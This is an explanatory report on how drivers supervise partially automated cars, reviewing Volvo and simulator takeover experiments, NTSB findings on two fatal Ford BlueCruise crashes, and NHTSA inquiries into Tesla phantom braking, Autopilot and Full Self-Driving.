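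The 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a real road. The track had no other traffic, and some drivers said that hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the garbage bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would. No group faced the same event while driving manually, so the experiments cannot show how many of the crashes the automation caused.

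### Waiting for the car to act

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video of the same 76 drivers to time each step of their response in a later analysis, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. They also divided the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the object, leaving out four who gave a middling answer. The table gives median times, in seconds before the car reached the object.

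| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Hands on the wheel, if they were off | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Started steering | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Hit the object | 21 drivers | none |

Drivers could briefly see the object from a bend about 11 seconds before they reached it, but the vehicle ahead then hid it again. Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the drivers with high trust began to steer 0.8 seconds later than the other group. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never steered.

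Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what drivers expected to see. An object ahead looks larger as the car approaches it, and a driver who expects the car to brake will let the object grow larger before deciding that something is wrong. They cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning as the vehicle ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic. The drivers with adaptive cruise control had reason to wait, because their cars normally braked for them.

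Of the Volvo drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act. They gave these answers, like the trust ratings, after the event, and a driver who has just done nothing may explain it by saying that she trusted the car. Expectation also doesn't fully explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the object. These 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

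### Whether easy takeover makes understanding unnecessary

Several of the Delft interviewees felt safe because they could quickly overrule the car. One driver, quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, found the Full Self-Driving Beta "really easy for taking over", since it would switch off if the wheel jerked against the driver's hands. The ease of taking over could be an argument against worrying much about whether drivers understand the car.

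The driver's job is to prevent harm, and she can often do that without knowing why the car acted as it did. She can see where the car is heading and where the road goes. If the car drifts towards the verge, she steers back, whether the cause is a faded lane marking or low sun. If this takes only a light push, she can also correct the car whenever she has a doubt. On this view, carmakers should make the car easy to overrule and leave engineers to work out its reasons.

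The reply is that a driver can correct the car only after she has noticed that its plan is wrong, and she has to notice in time:

time needed = time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Making takeover easy mainly shortens the time a driver needs to take control once she has decided to intervene. To notice an error early, she must have some idea of what the car is about to do. She may also need to know why the car is doing it to decide whether to intervene.

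*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) provides the best support for the argument. Drivers supervised a simulated car on a bend in 15-second trials. During each trial, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift, sometimes almost imperceptibly. The drivers could take over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. They left the road in only nine trials (0.25%), and they did not need to know why the steering had failed.

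Drivers also reacted more slowly when the error was gradual. Without a second task to do, their average response followed a simple rule, with all times in seconds:

time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time from the failure until the car would leave the road

When the car would have left the road three seconds after the failure, drivers took over after 1.6 seconds on average, with 1.4 seconds to spare. When it would have taken six seconds, they took over after 3.5 seconds, with 2.5 to spare. A listening task reduced the margin by about a tenth of a second. Reactions varied widely, and more between one driver's trials than between drivers. When Mole and colleagues used these results to simulate plausible failures on real roads, they predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

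The conditions were close to ideal for taking over, because the drivers had one job, knew that errors were likely and could see each error as a drift from the lane. Volvo's drivers had less reason to expect an error, and they did worse even at this simple kind of correction. Halfway through the second experiment by Victor and colleagues, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing, possibly because the lane was empty and they saw little danger.

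### When the car runs wide on a bend

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) tested a more urgent steering error in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*. They first drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a country road and found that the automation could run wide on tight bends, because regulations limit how hard it may corner. They then reproduced this in a simulator, with a vehicle approaching in the opposite lane.

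Of the 32 participants, 31 had the automation on when they reached the bend. All 31 cars crossed into the oncoming lane and spent an average of 1.9 seconds there. The car's warning appeared about a third of a second after it crossed the line, too late to have prompted the drivers' reactions. Paula and colleagues put the steering reaction time at 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with the 0.6 to 1.2 seconds that accident investigators normally assume for manual driving.

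Part of the delay came from the takeover. When the car began to cross the line, 29 drivers had their hands off the wheel, and they took an average of 0.44 seconds to put them back. An easier takeover would have saved some of that time, but the drivers recognised the problem only when the car was close to the line or crossing it. A driver who had known the car could not corner hard enough could have slowed down or started steering before the bend.

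Knowing the system's limits did not have that effect here. Half of the participants had used driver assistance before, and the researchers gave this half an information sheet on the system's limits, based on manufacturers' manuals. They spent as long in the oncoming lane as the other half. Like the Volvo drivers, they had read about the limits but did not expect the system to fail on the road ahead.

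Drivers also respond late to other road users. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, participants using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove manually. This held for all three hazards that developed into a real conflict.

A rough comparison of the experiments suggests that drivers' expectations can delay their response more than having to move their hands to the wheel. In the Volvo experiments, drivers with low trust steered 0.8 seconds earlier than those with high trust, nearly twice the time that Paula's drivers needed to get their hands on the wheel. The Volvo drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not steer earlier than the others. Pipkorn and colleagues caution that this result applies to an object straight ahead, and that hands on the wheel may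 still help when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

### When the right correction depends on the reason

Paula and colleagues also tested phantom braking, where taking over physically requires only pressing a pedal. The vehicle ahead moved into a left-turn lane and slowed. The simulated car continued straight in its lane, but its emergency braking system wrongly registered the turning vehicle as a stationary object in its path. The car braked hard, sounded a tone and showed a collision warning. A truck was following, so stopping was dangerous, and the driver could override the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

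| What the driver did before the car stopped | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did not move the foot | 9 |

The drivers who had read how to override the braking did no better than the others. Paula and colleagues suggest that these drivers had too little time to recall what they had read and acted on instinct. That is plausible, since drivers have years of practice at braking in an emergency and almost none at accelerating.

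But the hesitation is also reasonable, because the display was warning of a collision and overriding justified braking could be fatal, as with the child behind the parked truck. To choose correctly, the driver had to work out that the car was braking for the turning vehicle and see that the vehicle was no longer in the way. Even the seven drivers who overrode the braking took an average of 0.8 seconds to start moving their foot and another 1.1 seconds to press the pedal, and most of them hesitated in between.

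The result does not show how many of the other 25 were unsure why the car was braking and how many did not know which pedal to press. Asking them immediately afterwards what the car had braked for would have helped separate the two groups.

Easy takeover can therefore make up for a lack of understanding when the car visibly leaves its proper course and the driver is ready for it to fail. It helps less when the car wrongly does nothing, as with the garbage bag, because there is no wrong movement to correct until the car is already close.

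There is some direct evidence that a better mental model helps drivers respond faster when the automation fails to act. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* describes a simulator experiment by Gaspar and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control failed to detect an object ahead. Drivers with strong mental models of the system reacted faster than those with weak ones. To find out how far an easy takeover can make up for a weak mental model, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment and include failures to brake as well as steering errors.

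## Crash investigations and complaint files

A car can record its speed, pedal use and sometimes the driver's eyes, so investigators can compare the driver's account of a crash with data. The Delft interviewers could not do this. Two American agencies hold most of the public records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, collects crash reports and complaints and can seek recalls.

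### Two crashes with BlueCruise

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024. On the evening of 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E driving hands-free in the centre lane of an interstate in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the lane at 74.7 miles an hour, killing the Honda's driver. At 3:16 in the morning on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai at 72.4 miles an hour in a Philadelphia work zone with a limit of 45. The Hyundai's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota, and both died. The Mach-E and its driver did not brake or steer away in either crash.

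The San Antonio driver told police that he was following directions to a charging station. He said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the navigation screen.

Contrary to his account, the camera monitoring his eyes showed that in the last five seconds before the crash he looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The monitoring software still classed him as attentive, because a glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset its timer. He may have believed his account, since looking up so often could feel like watching the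 road.

The Philadelphia driver told police that her car was in "auto drive" mode and estimated her speed at no more than 64 miles an hour. The monitoring system recorded her as looking towards the windscreen throughout the five seconds before the crash. But a photograph it took two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position, the system counted looking at the phone as looking at the road.

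She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody documented when the sample was taken.

### Why the cars did not brake

Drivers usually wonder about a car's reasons when it does something odd, such as swerving. In the last five seconds before these crashes, the cars stayed in their lanes at an almost steady speed, and drivers needed to understand why the cars were not slowing down.

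One of the two systems that could have braked was the adaptive cruise control, which Ford designed to ignore stationary vehicles at highway speed to avoid phantom braking. The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 miles an hour, while Jacobs gave 62. "Stationary" here covers only vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving. A driver whose car has often stopped smoothly behind a queue may therefore conclude that it stops for stationary cars, when it had been tracking those cars since before they stopped.

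The other system was automatic emergency braking, which needs the camera and radar together to detect an object with very high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed.

In Philadelphia, one of the car's computers saved what the sensors had registered over the last two seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What the car registered in its path |
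|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, off to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | no vehicle |
| 0.4 | a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 | the same vehicle, 8 metres ahead, still with a confidence of 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the Hyundai. Emergency braking required a confidence of 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late to help, and nobody knows whether the warning sounded.

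So the car failed to brake for two reasons. It detected the Hyundai too late and with too little certainty for emergency braking, and at that speed its cruise control would not have responded to the Hyundai even with earlier detection. At 45 miles an hour, the cruise control's rule for disregarding the Hyundai would not have applied, and the driver could have seen the Hyundai for almost eight seconds instead of five.

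The same computer in the San Antonio car saved no data about the crash. Other data show that emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it. Nobody can say whether the car failed to detect the Honda or detected it but did not respond. A researcher who asked the driver why his car did not brake would have had no complete explanation to compare his answer with.

The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it does not mention the feature's 65-mile-an-hour limit. It also lists emergency braking as working up to the car's top speed for both moving and stationary vehicles, although it warns about vehicles without tail lights at night. A careful reader could easily have expected the car to brake for the Honda.

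From September 2029, a federal rule will require most new cars to be able to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 miles an hour. Between 62 and about 90, they must brake, but the rule does not specify how much they must slow down. Drivers will need to know the difference, because someone doing 74 who knows that her car will brake could wrongly assume that it will stop in time.

### Overreliance, distraction and alcohol

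The NTSB attributes the San Antonio crash to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and traces the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It lists the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. It attributes the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol (perhaps made worse by cannabis), distraction (probably by the phone), and overreliance on BlueCruise. It lists the driver's speed and Ford's decision to let the system run so far above the speed limit as contributing factors.

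The NTSB defines overreliance as using automation without monitoring it properly, or in situations for which it was not designed. This definition concerns a driver's behavior, whatever she believes about the car. A driver who thinks the car will stop for anything may overrely on it, but so may a driver who knows it won't stop for everything and reads a message because the road looks empty.

The NTSB states that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either the San Antonio or the Philadelphia crash. The evidence for this is thin. The San Antonio driver had bought the car new, it had covered more than 11,000 miles, and he had shown some knowledge of BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. But he declined an NTSB interview. Experience with a car also doesn't guarantee understanding, since the new owners in Carney's study still got a third of the questions about limits wrong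 after six months of use. In the Philadelphia case, the NTSB acknowledges that it could not establish how familiar the driver was with BlueCruise.

Even so, the two Ford crashes should not be blamed mainly on misunderstanding. The Volvo drivers who crashed on the test track were looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to act. There is no sign that either Ford driver was doing this, since neither seems to have recognised the stopped vehicle in time. If a false belief played a part, it was probably earlier, when the San Antonio driver decided that it was safe to study the screen. The Philadelphia driver was drunk enough to have crashed even without automation.

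The NTSB wants Ford to improve driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and restrict speeding, because it considers warnings a weak way to keep drivers engaged. Neither of its two recommendations to Ford concerns telling drivers about the 65-mile-an-hour limit. Better monitoring might well have helped in San Antonio whatever the driver believed, but it would do less for an attentive driver who sees a stopped car and expects BlueCruise to avoid it.

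### A disputed crash in Ohio

In May 2025, a new Ford F-150 pickup took an interstate exit near Toledo, Ohio, hit a guardrail and rolled over. According to The Wall Street Journal, the driver tapped the brakes to slow for the ramp, but the truck accelerated. His wife, a Ford engineer who was in the passenger seat, told the company that the truck had been drifting out of its lane and that BlueCruise would not turn off when he tried to turn it off. He later told a court that the cruise control had malfunctioned.

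Ford passed her account on to NHTSA, but then reported that data from the truck showed the driver had switched off the cruise control before the crash and pressed the accelerator all the way down. Ford told the newspaper that neither BlueCruise nor the cruise control was active in the last 20 seconds, and that any confusion was about the pedals.

Both sides agree that the driver tried to switch the system off, but they disagree about whether he succeeded. If Ford's data are right, he may have pressed the accelerator while meaning to brake. The truck would then have surged as he described, and if he thought the automation was still on, he would naturally have blamed it for a surge he had caused himself.

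But the data come from Ford, which made the truck and was already under federal investigation over BlueCruise. NHTSA declined to comment while that investigation was open, so the newspaper had no independent interpretation of the data to report. The driver paid a fine for a reduced charge, but that does not establish what the truck did. The pedal data also cannot show which pedal he meant to press.

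Federal investigators examined a similar question after a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver overrode Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, identifies the system as Full Self-Driving instead and adds that NHTSA is also investigating. The NTSB's finding is more independent than Ford's statement, but it too does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

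### Complaints about phantom braking

Many Tesla owners have complained about the opposite error, in which the car brakes when nothing is there. NHTSA opened an inquiry in February 2022, and its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. By the time it closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, the agency had received 1,182 complaints directly and 25,731 reports from Tesla. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), records no crashes or injuries among them.

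Drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

The shadows are a plausible cause, and one of the Delft interviewees had the same theory. But sunny roads are full of shadows, and a driver is more likely to notice one just after the car has braked. Testing the theory would require finding out how often the same cars crossed similar shadows without braking. Drivers can't do this from memory, so Tesla would need to search its recordings, including those of the many uneventful drives.

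NHTSA obtained data from Tesla, and some of the behaviour in the data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The switch may explain why the problem appeared when it did, but it does not show what a particular car detected in a particular incident. The closing summary does not match individual complaints with records of what the cars detected, so it confirms that many drivers had the same experience but not that they explained it correctly.

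The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how often the cars braked unnecessarily. Complaints to the agency rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the inquiry and news coverage. Tesla issued software updates for the problem in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, but some owners may also have got used to the braking and stopped reporting it. NHTSA closed the inquiry because the danger seemed low, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

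Drivers also use "phantom braking" to describe braking by more than one system. The inquiry covered slowing by the cruise control, including when Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on, but not automatic emergency braking, which works separately and gives a visible and audible warning. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11705810* (2025), a copy of a complaint about a newer Model Y, the owner reports that emergency braking activated on a residential street at night with Full Self-Driving engaged and nothing in sight. The owner may have identified the right system, but mentions no warning that would confirm it.

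Another complaint, copied in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11669845* (2025), concerns a Model Y that braked to a stop from about 40 miles an hour with neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving in use. The driver's spouse, who wrote the complaint, also calls this phantom braking. Treating every complaint that uses the phrase as evidence about partial automation would wrongly include this one.

### Autopilot and what drivers expected

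NHTSA's strongest statement about drivers' expectations comes from its Autopilot investigation, which closed in April 2024. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated.

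In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). For 109 of these, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes and for more than ten seconds in 19. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

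These figures are good evidence that drivers reacted late, but they do not show what the drivers expected. A driver may brake late because she is waiting for the car to brake or because she is looking at her phone. NHTSA inferred the gap in expectations partly from the car's design. Autopilot was easy to switch on, did much of the driving and did little to check that the driver was paying attention, and the agency thought its name suggested the car needed no driver. The inference is reasonable, and the surveys of Tesla owners support it, but the agency did not test what the drivers in these crashes knew.

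A smaller group of crashes comes closer to showing a specific misunderstanding. In 111 of the 467 crashes, the driver appears to have switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, perhaps without realising, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then left the road at speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off.

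Most of the Tesla owners in IIHS's survey wrongly thought that the steering would stay on in this situation. The crashes show how that mistake could injure someone, but they don't prove that the drivers who crashed had made it, because a distracted driver could also knock the wheel without noticing.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and changed the software to strengthen the warnings and reduce mode confusion. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked.

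### Full Self-Driving in glare and at red lights

NHTSA has two further files on Full Self-Driving. The table gives the latest known status of all four Tesla inquiries.

| Subject | Opened | Cars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom braking | February 2022 | 695,000 | closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Autopilot and drivers' attention | upgraded in June 2022 | 2.0 million | closed in April 2024 after a recall, with a follow-up on the remedy |
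| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million | upgraded in March 2026 to an engineering analysis |
| Full Self-Driving and traffic laws | October 2025 | 2.9 million | no closure reported by October 2026 |

The visibility file concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's software is supposed to detect when glare, dust or something similar has impaired its cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the car did not recognise the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In several, the car had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

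A driver can see that the sun is low, but not how badly it affects the cameras. If the car keeps its speed and gives no warning, she may reasonably assume the cameras still work well enough. She would be wrong, because the software that should have warned her had also failed. Tesla estimated that an update to its detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company also described limits in its internal data that, in the agency's view, may have led it to report too few crashes.

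The traffic-law file is larger and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six crashes, a car using Full Self-Driving entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Owners complained that the system failed to recognise traffic lights accurately or stop fully for them, and that Tesla had not fixed or acknowledged the problem. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* still listed the inquiry among NHTSA's actions.

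An owner who says that the car did not recognise a red light is guessing about what its cameras detected. The software might instead have detected the light but assigned it to the wrong lane, or planned a path through the junction anyway. The driver cannot tell these failures apart, but Tesla's engineers might be able to by rerunning the recorded scene with the light changed.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the system was on. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not independently confirmed this, though the car's logs could be used to do so.

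### Missing data and selected cases

Federal rules for crash recorders in American cars cover data such as speed and braking, but do not require a record of whether partial automation was on or what it had detected. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB first asked for US recording requirements in 2017, but in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider them.

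Ford recorded the data voluntarily, and investigators needed its help to read it. Without that help, the NTSB and the police could not have established that BlueCruise was on. The two seconds of data from the Philadelphia crash were too few to show when the car ahead had swerved, and therefore how long the driver could have seen the Hyundai.

Carmakers also differ in how many crashes they learn about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars sent automatically. Ford's cars did not transmit whether the airbags had inflated, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Tesla misses crashes too, because it receives data mostly when an airbag or similar device has gone off, and airbags inflate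 in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Comparing the two totals would therefore reveal little about which company's drivers understand their cars better.

Crash files also omit drivers who misunderstood the car but met no stopped vehicle, and drivers who recognised the danger and took over. Complaints are selected differently, because owners write to NHTSA when they can find no reason for what the car did, and rarely when the reason soon becomes clear, such as a child running out just after the car brakes. The agency has received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise and Ford's other automated features. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that about three dozen of these involved crashes, nine of them with hands-free BlueCruise. These counts don't show how many drivers could have explained what their car was doing.

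A better recorder would fill many of these gaps, but it would not record what the driver expected the car to do. Investigators have to ask drivers about this, preferably before they learn what the data show. The NTSB interviewed neither BlueCruise driver, and the police interviews it describes did not establish whether either driver had expected the car to brake for a stopped vehicle.
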